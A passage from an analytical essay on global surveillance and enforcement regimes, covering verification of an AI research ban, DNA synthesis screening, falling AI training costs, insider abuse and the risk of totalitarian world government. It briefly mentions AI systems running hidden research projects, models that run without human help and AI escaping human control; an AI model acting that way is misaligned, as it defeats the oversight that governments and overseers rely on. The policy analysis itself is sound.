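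Controlling scarce equipment helps the regime much less here. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the technical innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers developed around half of these innovations with less than 8 H100-equivalents, half the size at which the agreement requires clusters to be registered. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

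The paper lists 28 mechanisms for checking compliance. Eight concern covert projects, twelve concern organizations that have declared themselves to the authorities, and five concern the use of declared chips. The remaining three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from existing or spreading. Scher thinks whistleblowers and traditional intelligence gathering would probably work best against covert projects. Rewards for informants would be modeled on an American program for reporting financial crime, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

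Declared organizations would face closer supervision. Software could screen their code for forbidden experiments and show inspectors only the suspicious parts, much like Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog. Inspectors could also work on site full time, as they do at American nuclear power plants. Signed statements from employees would be cheap but weaker, because a highly competent violator could get round them. Polygraphs are also a weaker option, because scientists have not established that they are reliable for screening staff.

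Many of these measures, such as interviews with researchers, software that records activity on work devices, and bans on personal phones in offices, monitor people. A regime meant to control materials and equipment would therefore end up monitoring AI researchers too. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, fewer than one in 80,000 worldwide.

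Deterrence should also work better on AI researchers than on Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Most researchers want legal, well-paid jobs, and investors avoid illegal projects. Scher guesses that criminalization would cut the total effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls this figure speculative. However, a government running a secret program could protect its researchers from prosecution.

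Controlling chips would still help enforce the research ban. Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. If inspectors monitor every big cluster, they can check whether a training run uses methods that nobody had published before the ban. A covert group might then be unable to exploit a good idea it developed on a few chips. This protection fails if the group also has a large secret data center, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

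Automation makes that problem worse. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement takes effect. A secret project today needs skilled people, any of whom might talk. A project run by capable AI systems could get those skills by copying a model. It would need little else besides chips, and it would leave few human witnesses to interview. However, the authorities could monitor AI systems more intensively than human researchers without raising the same legal and moral objections.

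### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biology offers a working example of the same approach. Laboratories commonly order synthetic DNA from specialized companies, which can check orders for dangerous sequences before filling them. Honest customers need not notice the check, and nobody has to monitor their work in the laboratory.

For years, such screening was voluntary. On November 5, 2026, the US government issued a national policy that makes it a condition of federal support. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the journal *Science*, researchers with federal funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and related molecules from officially approved suppliers. They will also have to use approved suppliers for benchtop synthesizers, machines that let a laboratory make its own. Approved suppliers must verify their customers' identity and screen orders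 for potentially dangerous sequences. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days.

The policy does not cover researchers without federal funding and has no force outside the United States. It applies to newly sold benchtop machines but not to the many already in laboratories, although it encourages manufacturers to buy these back. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that the responsible agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, will have enough money to do the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes that suppliers will start screening all their customers, whether or not they have federal funding.

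Only Congress can require that of everyone in the United States. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that legislators could close the gap with an existing text. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have their own screening initiatives. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American requirements could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would adopt them to keep access to the American market. This could plausibly reach commercial suppliers, but it gives a hostile government no reason to cooperate.

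Even the advocates' goals fall well short of complete coverage. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) hope that by 2030 more than 80 percent of suppliers of DNA and benchtop machines will screen both orders and customers. They also want 90 percent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. The world could meet both goals even if about a quarter of suppliers did not screen properly or missed dangerous sequences. That would be a great improvement on voluntary screening and would stop many careless or poorly informed attempts, but the miss rate would still be far too high for Bostrom's single-release pathogen.

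DNA is harder to control than chips because its production is more dispersed. Three companies make the world's high-bandwidth memory, whereas any laboratory with a benchtop machine can produce DNA. In both cases, authorities must also deal with equipment that people bought before the rules existed. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but only one tool among many. She also wants more investment in vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural pandemics too.

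### Where the inputs are already everywhere

Controlling materials and equipment does not help when the necessary items are common. In the "easy nukes" scenario, inspectors would have no supplier to watch and no suspicious purchase to investigate, and a register of people who owned glass, metal and batteries would list almost everyone. Confiscating these items would mean searching every home, the kind of intrusion the approach was supposed to avoid.

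AI could move in the same direction. If dangerous training became possible on ordinary home computers, Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor them all and think it would be wrong to try. A way to build AI without specialized chips would create a similar problem. Their research ban is meant to keep AI dependent on scarce hardware, so the case for controlling that hardware depends in part on successfully monitoring the people who might make it unnecessary.

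Controlling materials and equipment can't stop threats that need no scarce input, and these are the threats the panopticon was meant to address. Even Garfinkel (2018), in *The future of surveillance*, thinks that if anyone could build a nuclear weapon from household materials, catching the people who planned to use one would probably require "some very pervasive form of surveillance".

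## The view that falling costs defeat every such regime in the end

On this view, every surveillance-and-enforcement regime eventually fails because the forbidden act keeps getting cheaper. An input that is scarce when the regime begins may become common, or almost unnecessary, some years later. In the "easy nukes" story, by contrast, glass and batteries were already common before anyone thought of a bomb.

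### From one expensive project to thousands of cheap ones

According to this view, the cost of reproducing a capability falls once somebody has demonstrated it, so more actors can afford it. The authorities have to watch each of them, and eventually there are too many to watch.

For AI, the first step depends on which cost is meant. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, distinguishes the cost of training the best model of the day, which rises every year, from the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability, which falls quickly. A government worried about terrorists engineering smallpox cares about the fixed level. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

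Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. At first, inspectors could track large shipments and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because soil contains a little uranium. The regime would grow more invasive and less effective. Real nuclear weapons have not developed this way, which helps explain why controls on fissile material have lasted.

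In Sytsma's RAND model, each actor weighs the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. The enforcement burden depends on the gap between the number of actors who want the capability at its current cost and the number the regime tolerates having it. That gap widens as the cost falls.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 10 actors would pay $1 billion for a capability, 100 would pay $100 million, and 1,000 would pay $10 million. The regime tolerates the first 10 and can police 500 others. When the capability costs $100 million, the regime can easily police the other 90 actors, but at $10 million there are 990, which is too many. If the cost fell by two-thirds each year, doubling the regime's capacity to 1,000 would delay its failure by only about seven and a half months.

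Sytsma argues that a regime fails only when three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them, so falling costs do not guarantee failure. One option is to make the capability more expensive, for example through export controls. This mainly affects actors for whom it was barely worth the price, so it does least to stop the most determined. Another is to choose enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. One example is recording chips at the factory, because the work depends on the number of factories and chips rather than on how many people want them.

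Raising the cost of a project delays it for only a limited time. If a control multiplies the cost by *F*, and the underlying cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, the delay in years is log *F* divided by log *r*. With costs falling threefold a year, a control that made a project ten times as expensive would delay it by 2.1 years. To get another 2.1 years, the authorities would have to raise the cost tenfold again.

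### How quickly a project shrinks

The same formula gives how long a forbidden project takes to shrink. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today and that the computing needed falls by a factor of three each year. The project would need 10,000 chips after about 2.1 years and 100 after about 6.3 years.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023, and later estimates are mostly higher. Anson Ho reviewed them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). Ho's best guess is that the computing needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between twofold and fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a yearly fall of 16-fold or 60-fold, depending on the averaging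 method, and an overall forecast of about 20-fold for the following year.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Years to 10,000 chips | Years to 100 chips | Years to 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 3.3 | 10.0 | 12.6 |
| 3-fold | 2024 study | 2.1 | 6.3 | 8.0 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 20-fold | MIRI's expectation | 0.8 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
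| 50-fold | High end of Epoch AI's range | 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unregistered. At Ho's best guess, the number of chips a project needs would fall from 100,000 to 16 in less than four years.

Cheaper hardware lowers the price further. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computing per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.1 billion and 100 about $3.1 million. After three years of hardware progress, the same computing power as those 100 chips would cost less than $1 million and fit in a smaller building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the pace of both trends determines how long present enforcement measures will work.

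These rates are very uncertain. Researchers usually estimate them by comparing how much computing it took to train models of similar ability from different dates, but developers often keep that figure secret. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also reaches a median of about tenfold by one such method, but its individual results range from twofold to 400-fold, and it warns that the method is unreliable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a range of two- to sixfold from a 2024 study. As late as October 2026, Tadepalli found in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that sources disagreed by a factor of ten.

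Ho also doubts that better algorithms explain most of the fall. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, the later model would have been about a million times more efficient, although the two designs are not that different. Much of the gain probably came from better training data, including text written by larger models. DistilBERT, an early model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the computing, not counting the computing used to train the teacher. A hidden project could therefore expect such savings only if it could learn from a stronger model that somebody had already built.

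### What an indefinite ban would take

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that, because of falling costs, sustaining such a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he admits this is uncertain. By an indefinite pause, he means legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years. He puts the chance of such restrictions at between 10 and 50 percent.

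He begins with the incentive to defect. Governments agree that tax havens hurt them, yet havens persist because each one profits. A country that developed advanced AI while others abstained would gain far more, so he thinks a long pause would probably require a world government. He also expects the technology to become cheap enough for private groups to develop. He calculates from an estimate of the human brain's computing that 10^24 operations should eventually be enough to train human-level AI. That much computing cost about $1 million in 2023.

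The brain shows that cheap intelligence is physically possible, but not how soon engineers could build it. The tax-haven comparison also understates how hard governments might try to stop evasion. They tolerate havens partly because they can bear the lost revenue, but a government that expected a catastrophe might threaten force.

The Internet Governance Project (IGP), Milton Mueller's research group, thinks a global pause would fail even sooner. It was responding to the AI company Anthropic, which said in June 2026 that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. IGP had already argued in the journal *Telecommunications Policy* that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union wouldn't trust one another enough to stop or to let rivals inspect their best hardware and software. Even if inspectors caught every violation,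 the other governments could not force a powerful state to comply. IGP thinks a pause that worked would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

Mueller's objection does not depend on falling costs, because a powerful state could refuse to cooperate even if AI never got any cheaper. Matthew Barnett's argument applies later, to a regime that the great powers have agreed to and want to keep. Their agreement would not solve the problem he raises, nor would a cheap way to monitor every chip make an unwilling state cooperate.

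In *Regulating AI Development*, the physicist Steven Koonin (2026) compares AI with greenhouse gases, where countries signed ambitious agreements and then missed, revised or abandoned their targets. He expects the temptation to defect to be stronger with AI because it also brings military advantages. Restraint would also mean giving up better cancer diagnosis and faster drug development, which doctors, farmers and patients would notice. For this reason, Koonin calls sustained restraint "probably unsustainable".

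Koonin is less convincing on detection. He argues that training a dangerous model leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from weather forecasting, and that it could be done in a bedroom. This may become true of small projects. But a cluster of 100,000 chips is a large industrial site, and inspectors inside it could examine the code and rerun the work. Koonin describes what a regime would face after costs had fallen a long way, not at the start.

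### Developments that would be hard to undo

Unlike Matthew Barnett, Peter Barnett of MIRI wants governments to keep the ability to halt AI development, through the regime that Scher and colleagues proposed. In *The Closing Window* (2026), he lists 15 developments that could put that regime out of reach and judges how reversible each would be.

| Area | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
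|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Subversion of chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | None |
| Limits on training | None | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | Continued efficiency gains; new kinds of AI, or gains from running models for longer |
| Dangerous models | None | None | Their development; their release; the release of models that can run without human help |
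| Politics | AI companies' influence; states refusing inspection; weak deterrence | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | None |

Everything in the last column is knowledge or software. A government can recover smuggled chips with some effort, but it cannot make researchers everywhere forget a better training method.

Dangerous models matter most for the argument about costs because they make costs fall suddenly instead of gradually. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Anyone who obtained a copy would start at the end of the decline shown in the earlier table. Deletion wouldn't reliably solve this, since nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that no copy remains. Peter Barnett therefore wants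 the regime to prevent such models from being trained.

He sees no clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, and nobody knows what a model will be able to do until its developers have trained it. Governments might recognize the point of no return only after passing it. He recommends acting early on measures that cost little now, such as tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated in a few places and developing ways to monitor their use.

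### Whether bans can stop the fall

Defenders of a regime can reply that AI gets cheaper because people do research and build better chips, and that a government can restrict both. Peter Barnett thinks governments would need some limits on research for restraint to last more than a few months.

Good evidence suggests that limits on computing would also slow the research. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested how much computing individual innovations save and found that the biggest ones help large training runs far more than small ones. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore have come from building ever larger models, which the regime would forbid. However, the experiments used much smaller models than today's, and the paper extrapolates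 from them across five powers of ten.

This weakens one of Matthew Barnett's premises, that small-scale work sustains most progress in algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which AI abilities eventually stagnate once training runs stop growing. But it also suggests that a long limit on computing could lead developers to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

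By a rough calculation, a research ban might mean that a project took 30 years instead of three to shrink from 100,000 chips to 100. This assumes that the ban would leave 10 percent of the research effort, the upper end of Scher's guess, and that this effort would produce 10 percent of the progress, so that a tenfold yearly fall became a fall of about 1.26-fold. But researchers often duplicate one another's work, an effect that Tadepalli includes in a model of AI research, so losing 90 percent of them might slow progress by much less than 90 percent. If progress slowed by only two thirds, the same shrinkage would take nine years.

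AI systems that do research could undo even that gain. In 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations, AI progress kept accelerating while computing power and the number of human researchers stayed fixed. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, which the regime would restrict most tightly, so the figure is probably too high for a small hidden project.

A ban on hardware production could plausibly hold for much longer than a ban on ideas, because a few plants make nearly all advanced AI chips and, as Peter Barnett notes, new manufacturing processes have historically taken decades to mature. Matthew Barnett argues that even if an international ban raised the cost of computer hardware by 1,000 percent, continued progress might bring it back down within a decade. His arithmetic is right, since prices that halve every two or three years would undo an elevenfold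 increase in about 7 to 10 years, but he assumes that hardware keeps improving at its usual pace under a ban meant to stop it.

Both bans extend the life of a regime, perhaps by decades, but neither makes it permanent unless progress stops completely. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary competition between AI developers. Companies that keep their discoveries secret can delay poorer rivals, but the rivals eventually catch up unless shared progress falls to zero.

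### What the extra time is good for

A temporary regime can succeed if something else makes it unnecessary before it fails. Toner calls the period between the first demonstration of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could stockpile protective equipment, develop antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, or help power companies improve their cybersecurity. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of the capability or by forecasting the capability earlier, and forecasting requires no control over anyone.

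The buffer may be short. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) cites cybersecurity evaluations that the UK AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The leading models that anyone can download performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. No one had seriously tried to prevent the spread, so a regime might lengthen the lag, but new vaccines and safer power grids usually take years. Toner accepts that preparation might fail if several dangers arrived together or if a new technique suddenly made already available models more capable. She is also much less confident that adaptation would work against AI systems that escaped human control.

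Ending a temporary regime could be difficult too. In 2011 Germany suspended some of its nuclear power generation for three months, and the suspension became part of a plan to close every plant. Matthew Barnett expects an AI pause to go the same way, because nobody may be able to prove that a new system is safe. Meanwhile, the chips and ideas that developers were not allowed to combine might accumulate, so lifting the ban would cause a sudden jump in AI abilities. A longer pause would make the jump larger and give governments more reason to extend the pause.

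Even so, this is the strongest case for a regime that cannot last. A government does not need to control a pathogen's design forever if it can develop and distribute a vaccine in five years, but this argument fails where no defense is possible.

### Inputs that may stay scarce

Even with an AI model's help, someone who wants to start an outbreak must still obtain DNA, grow a pathogen and release it. Sytsma recommends using the delay that controls provide to develop safeguards around such inputs, which may remain scarce after the models have become common. Koonin, who thinks a comprehensive AI treaty would be futile, supports one such safeguard, international screening of DNA orders, because it is narrow, inspectors can partly verify it, and few people have a legitimate use for dangerous sequences.

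Controlling the physical inputs to an attack could outlast control of the models, but only while those inputs stay scarce. Benchtop DNA machines already make synthetic DNA easier to obtain, and Koonin warns that AI could design dangerous sequences that screening databases don't recognize. Cyberattacks may have hardly any physical input to guard, since an attacker with a capable model needs little more than a computer and an internet connection.

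Fissile material has stayed scarce even though knowledge of how nuclear weapons work has spread for eighty years. Even if anyone could get every step of the design from an AI model, inspectors could still count the plutonium.

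## The view that the danger comes from those who run the regime

Some critics think the people best placed to evade a surveillance-and-enforcement regime are its own officers and the governments that control it. The inspectors who count plutonium, for example, have access to it themselves. Unlike an outsider, who has to avoid attention, an officer has a legitimate reason to be there and knows what colleagues will check. These critics also fear that a faction could take over the whole regime and use it to rule.

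### Officers who misuse their access

In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people and sickened 17 in the United States. The Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone. According to the legal blog beSpacific, Ivins had long studied anthrax at the US Army's institute for infectious diseases, which develops defenses against biological weapons. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) reports that the investigation involved 9,100 interviews on six continents.

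People still dispute the finding. Ivins died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors had brought charges, so no court ever tested the evidence. His lawyers maintained his innocence, and a National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. Nobody stopped the deadly letters, whether they came from a scientist whom the government trusted with anthrax, as the FBI concluded, or from someone else who escaped the largest investigation of a bioweapons attack in American history.

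Officers who misuse surveillance often have petty motives, like the National Security Agency employees who looked up their partners. In a 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the agency's inspector general, George Ellard, described 12 confirmed cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. One man searched for a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and auditors noticed within four days. Another monitored women's phone numbers for about five years, until one woman suspected that he was listening to her calls. Twelve cases are few for such a large agency, but they include only the misuse that was discovered.

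Even a few malicious officers could matter a great deal. At the low end of Bostrom's guess, one person in a million would destroy a city regardless of the punishment, or about 8,300 people worldwide. If the panopticon employed 18 million officers, the higher of the two staffing estimates given earlier, about 18 of them would be among those people. If the regime stopped 999 in 1,000 attempts by the public but only half of those by its own officers, about eight members of the public and nine officers would succeed. Officers would then cause about half the disasters while making up 0.2 percent of the population. Screening would reduce the number of malicious officers, though the job might also attract the people the screeners hoped to exclude.

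Governments can evade the rules even more easily, because they decide what the rules forbid. A state can call a weapons laboratory defensive, exempt it from inspection, or cheat on a treaty. Bostrom writes that the regime could in theory come from a single superpower strong enough to impose it on everyone else in an emergency. No outside body could then inspect the superpower.

### The costs of more governance

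Bostrom says almost nothing in his paper about the drawbacks of stronger policing and world governance, because he considers them already well known. Hanson objects in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Bostrom looks to the future for new benefits of governance and should look there for new costs too. Hanson also repeats a lawyers' warning that "bad cases make bad law". It is hard to weigh an unlikely catastrophe that more governance would prevent against an unlikely one that it would cause, and doing so requires describing both.

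This is a fair criticism of the paper's emphasis, although Bostrom says plainly that it offers no overall judgment. He also names one very large downside of a world government, which is that it would be a "single point of failure", because a harmful ideology or special interest that captured it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. In a footnote, Bostrom considers rulers willing to kill much of their own population. Today that would usually provoke a revolt and wreck the economy, but a centralized AI police force could suppress the revolt and robots could replace the workers. Bostrom adds that rulers this secure and rich would often have less reason to kill anyone.

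Tabarrok goes further in *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, arguing that a world government with total surveillance would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. States have come closer than anyone else to killing 15 percent of the world's population, Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Tabarrok's examples include the Mongol conquests, which may have killed more than 10 percent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge, who killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's people. Many of the worst mass killings took place inside a single state, so abolishing borders would not have prevented them.

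The argument continues that a government can prevent catastrophes for centuries only if it stays in power for centuries, so even well-meaning rulers would have a reason to crush dissent and find scapegoats. They would also have a reason to hold back harmless inventions, since new industries create rich people who demand political influence. And they would want better weapons than anyone else. Bostrom himself suggests that a world authority might keep a nuclear arsenal in case somebody secretly built one. The regime could therefore develop the technologies it existed to suppress, while no independent laboratory was free to work on defenses.

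Tabarrok's most persuasive point is that governments with the power to solve a problem may not use it. Governments could already stop subsidizing fossil fuels, for example, but most still do it. The argument is weaker where Tabarrok guesses that at least 15 percent of people would strongly resent the regime and suggests that executing dissenters could itself be a catastrophe, because few governments kill everyone who resents them. The historical comparison is also limited. The philosopher Huemer (2020) points out that until now only governments could kill more than a few thousand people, so they were bound to have the worst record. Huemer expects technology to change that.

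*The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that a world system of governance would significantly reduce the risk of extinction, partly by easing competition between great powers. But the system it describes consists of institutions that settle disputes and build trust, which need not involve making everyone wear a camera. This argument and the argument that the danger comes from those who run a surveillance regime could both be right, because they may apply to different kinds of world government.

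### Why a totalitarian world state could last

The main totalitarian states of the twentieth century were short-lived. Hitler's regime fell to foreign armies after less than 13 years. The Soviet Union and China became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2005), asks whether this was inevitable or just lucky.

Caplan argues that a totalitarian state that coexists with freer ones has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, or it will fall dangerously far behind its rivals. But what they learn tends to undermine their faith in the system, and some start to reform it when they take over. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so its leaders could grow up knowing of nothing better, and no foreign army could take advantage if the economy stagnated. Its victims would also have nowhere to flee, a danger that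 the Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* emphasizes.

80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists the technologies that Caplan worries could also help such a state: better surveillance, techniques for engineering people's behavior, and medicine that greatly extends a dictator's life. If the dictator lived long enough, succession would hardly be a problem.

North Korea fits Caplan's theory poorly. It borders a far richer and freer country, yet power has passed from father to son twice without the regime becoming much milder. A participant in Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* suggests that most dictators eliminate anyone as ruthless as themselves, which leaves only milder people to succeed them, but that a dictator with a trusted son can train a ruthless heir. If that is right, a regime might solve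 its succession problem even without conquering the world.

In a later Econlib post (2008), Caplan estimates a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. Spread evenly, that is about half a percent per century. He admits that the 5 percent involves guesswork. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, since Caplan's estimate requires the regime to last only a thousand years.

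Caplan finds one route to this outcome particularly frightening: exaggerated fears of doomsday persuade countries to unite, and the union turns totalitarian. He admits he has never lost a night's sleep over it.

### Too weak and too strong at once

Critics of universal surveillance often say both that determined people could evade it and that nobody could get rid of it. These complaints seem to contradict each other, because if one person can evade the authorities, a resistance movement might be able to as well.

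A revolution takes thousands of people, while an attack may take only one. Suppose the authorities have a 1 percent chance of detecting any one plotter, independently of the others. A lone attacker then has a 99 percent chance of going unnoticed. If a revolution needs 1,000 conspirators, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is 0.99 raised to the power 1,000, or about 0.004 percent. Surveillance this poor would do little to stop someone making a pathogen at home, but it would protect a government well if one arrest were enough to expose the conspiracy.

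*Singleton*, an essay on world government, accordingly sets popular revolution aside and examines how tyrannies change from within. Caplan (2007), in *Mises’ democracy–dictatorship equivalence theorem*, likewise argues that the economist Ludwig von Mises seriously overestimated how much the threat of revolution restrains dictators. The remaining routes to change are coups and reform from above, like the changes that followed the deaths of Stalin and Mao. A participant in an Econlib discussion of George Orwell thinks Orwell badly underrated conflict inside the ruling party, and expects such conflict to destabilize most totalitarian regimes.

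A regime could therefore control the public well but its own elite badly. Officials with access to dangerous materials could misuse them, and the public could not remove those officials. This combination should worry Bostrom's readers most, because it brings oppression without the safety that was supposed to justify it.

The obvious remedy, tighter control of the elite, also makes the regime harder to end. 80,000 Hours expects that better lie detectors could help a totalitarian state keep out everyone who didn't truly believe in its ideology. The same machines might expose a scientist who planned to steal a pathogen, but they would also expose a future reformer like Gorbachev.

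The two complaints don't apply equally to every regime. Governments could withdraw from the chip agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, and its inspectors would have no army, so it might well be too weak, but it could be removed. The fear of permanence applies mainly to a regime that has its own police and no rival states.

### Whether surveillance creates new enemies

Ćirković worries that surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, the few people willing to destroy civilization. In the vicious circle Ćirković describes, wider surveillance slides towards totalitarianism, which radicalizes more people, and the larger threat then seems to justify still more surveillance. The main example comes from Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, in which a young astrophysicist watches Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. But the novel also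 has a billionaire radicalized by environmentalism, so tyranny is not the only cause even in the fiction.

Research on real repression gives Ćirković partial support. *The Impact of British Counterterrorist Strategies on Political Violence in Northern Ireland* (LaFree, Dugan and Korte, 2009) examined six measures that Britain took between 1969 and 1992. Overall, the results fitted the theory of backlash better than that of deterrence. Attacks became significantly less likely after only one measure, a military operation that sent in large numbers of troops. In other conflicts, however, repression sometimes increased dissent and sometimes reduced it, according to Davenport's 2007 review, *State Repression and Political Order*.

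Most of this research concerns curfews, arrests and killings, which people resent more than a camera they hardly notice. It also concerns large political movements. Someone who would fight to drive out an army would not necessarily kill a billion strangers, and there are too few cases of people who would do that to study. The vicious circle is plausible, but nobody knows how strong it would be.

Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, so doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly small amount. That estimate, however, reflects uncertainty about how many attackers an unknown technology would require. If a weapon is so destructive that a single success is enough, doubling the number of attempts can nearly double the risk. With a miss rate of one in 1,000, the chance of at least one success is 9.5 percent for 100 attempts and 18.1 percent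 for 200. A regime that doubled the number of attackers would have to halve its miss rate to keep the risk about the same.

Ćirković proposes shrinking the group instead, by opposing totalitarian movements and helping people abandon extremist beliefs. Ćirković suggests that people who turned to extremism because they hated tyranny may be easier to reach, since their hatred had a moral basis. Ćirković offers no tested program and accepts that the group would never shrink to zero, so the proposal could gain time but could not replace interception. Unlike a panopticon, it would do little harm if the vulnerable world hypothesis turned out to be false.

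### Who watches the officers

In Bostrom's design, software and other people monitor the officers who monitor everyone else. This would help with cases like those at the NSA, where an audit caught one man within days but another continued for years because there was no effective check. But the people who monitor the officers need monitoring too, and so would anyone added to monitor them.

Dividing authority avoids a top layer. Under Bostrom's "structured transparency", the system operates only if several independent parties agree. Suppose there are three, each with a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. There is a 0.1 percent chance that all three are corrupt and can abuse the system together, but a 27 percent chance that at least one is corrupt and can block an investigation of its friends. If any two of the three could authorize action, the chance of each problem would be 2.8 percent.

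| Rule for three parties | Corrupt parties can abuse the system | Corrupt parties can block an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Any two must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Any one can act alone | 27.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring any two of the three parties to agree keeps both problems fairly rare, but making either one rarer makes the other much more common. The figures apply only if the parties are independent. If one government appoints all three, or all three adopt the same ideology, the protection largely disappears. Dividing authority is a real improvement, but people who want to control the regime will then compete to control the appointments.

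Ordinary citizens, like the random panels of 100 in Bostrom's variant, are harder to capture, because a conspirator could not easily bribe a different panel every time. The panels are less reliable against prejudice, since an anonymized clip may still reveal the wearer's religion or dress. If 5 percent of citizens would vote to investigate any member of an unpopular group, an innocent member's clip would get the ten votes needed to reach the authorities about 3 percent of the time. If 20 percent would, it would reach them more than 99 percent of the time. The citizens also judge only the clips that the software sends them, so anyone who controlled the software could keep a friend's clips from reaching a panel.

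Replacing officers with software could make small abuses rarer, because it would remove many human temptations, such as using the system to look up a former girlfriend. But it could also make the capture of the whole regime much worse. Past rulers needed thousands of soldiers, clerks and police officers, any of whom might refuse an order or warn its victims. Whoever controlled the software in Bostrom's centralized AI police force would need far fewer people to cooperate.

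Bostrom admits that safeguards might fail. Insiders could subvert the project while building it, or a design flaw might appear only after a period of normal operation. Even a system that worked perfectly could inspire imitations without the same protections. *Stable totalitarianism* similarly argues that humanity may need monitoring and enforcement to stop the misuse of powerful technologies, but that the institutions that provide them concentrate power that totalitarian actors could capture.

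Bostrom's best reply is that refusing to build a system may not avoid the danger, because frightened governments could start a reckless project in a crisis. A careful project begun in calm times could take its place. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance of such a crisis and a 30 percent chance that the reckless project would end in tyranny. Waiting then carries a 6 percent risk of tyranny, and building the careful system now would lower the total risk if its own chance of ending in tyranny were below 6 percent. But this works only if the careful system's safeguards survive the crisis, because frightened governments could remove them instead of building a new system.

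## How reliable the regime would have to be

A regime could miss too many attacks even if its officers never abused their power. How reliable it would have to be depends largely on how many people attempt attacks, and guesses at that number range from a handful to thousands.

### The miss rate that a given risk allows

If people make *N* independent attempts a year and the regime's miss rate is *m*, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds that year is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*N*, which is close to *N* × *m* when that product is small. With ten attempts a year and a miss rate of one in 1,000, the chance is about 1 percent.

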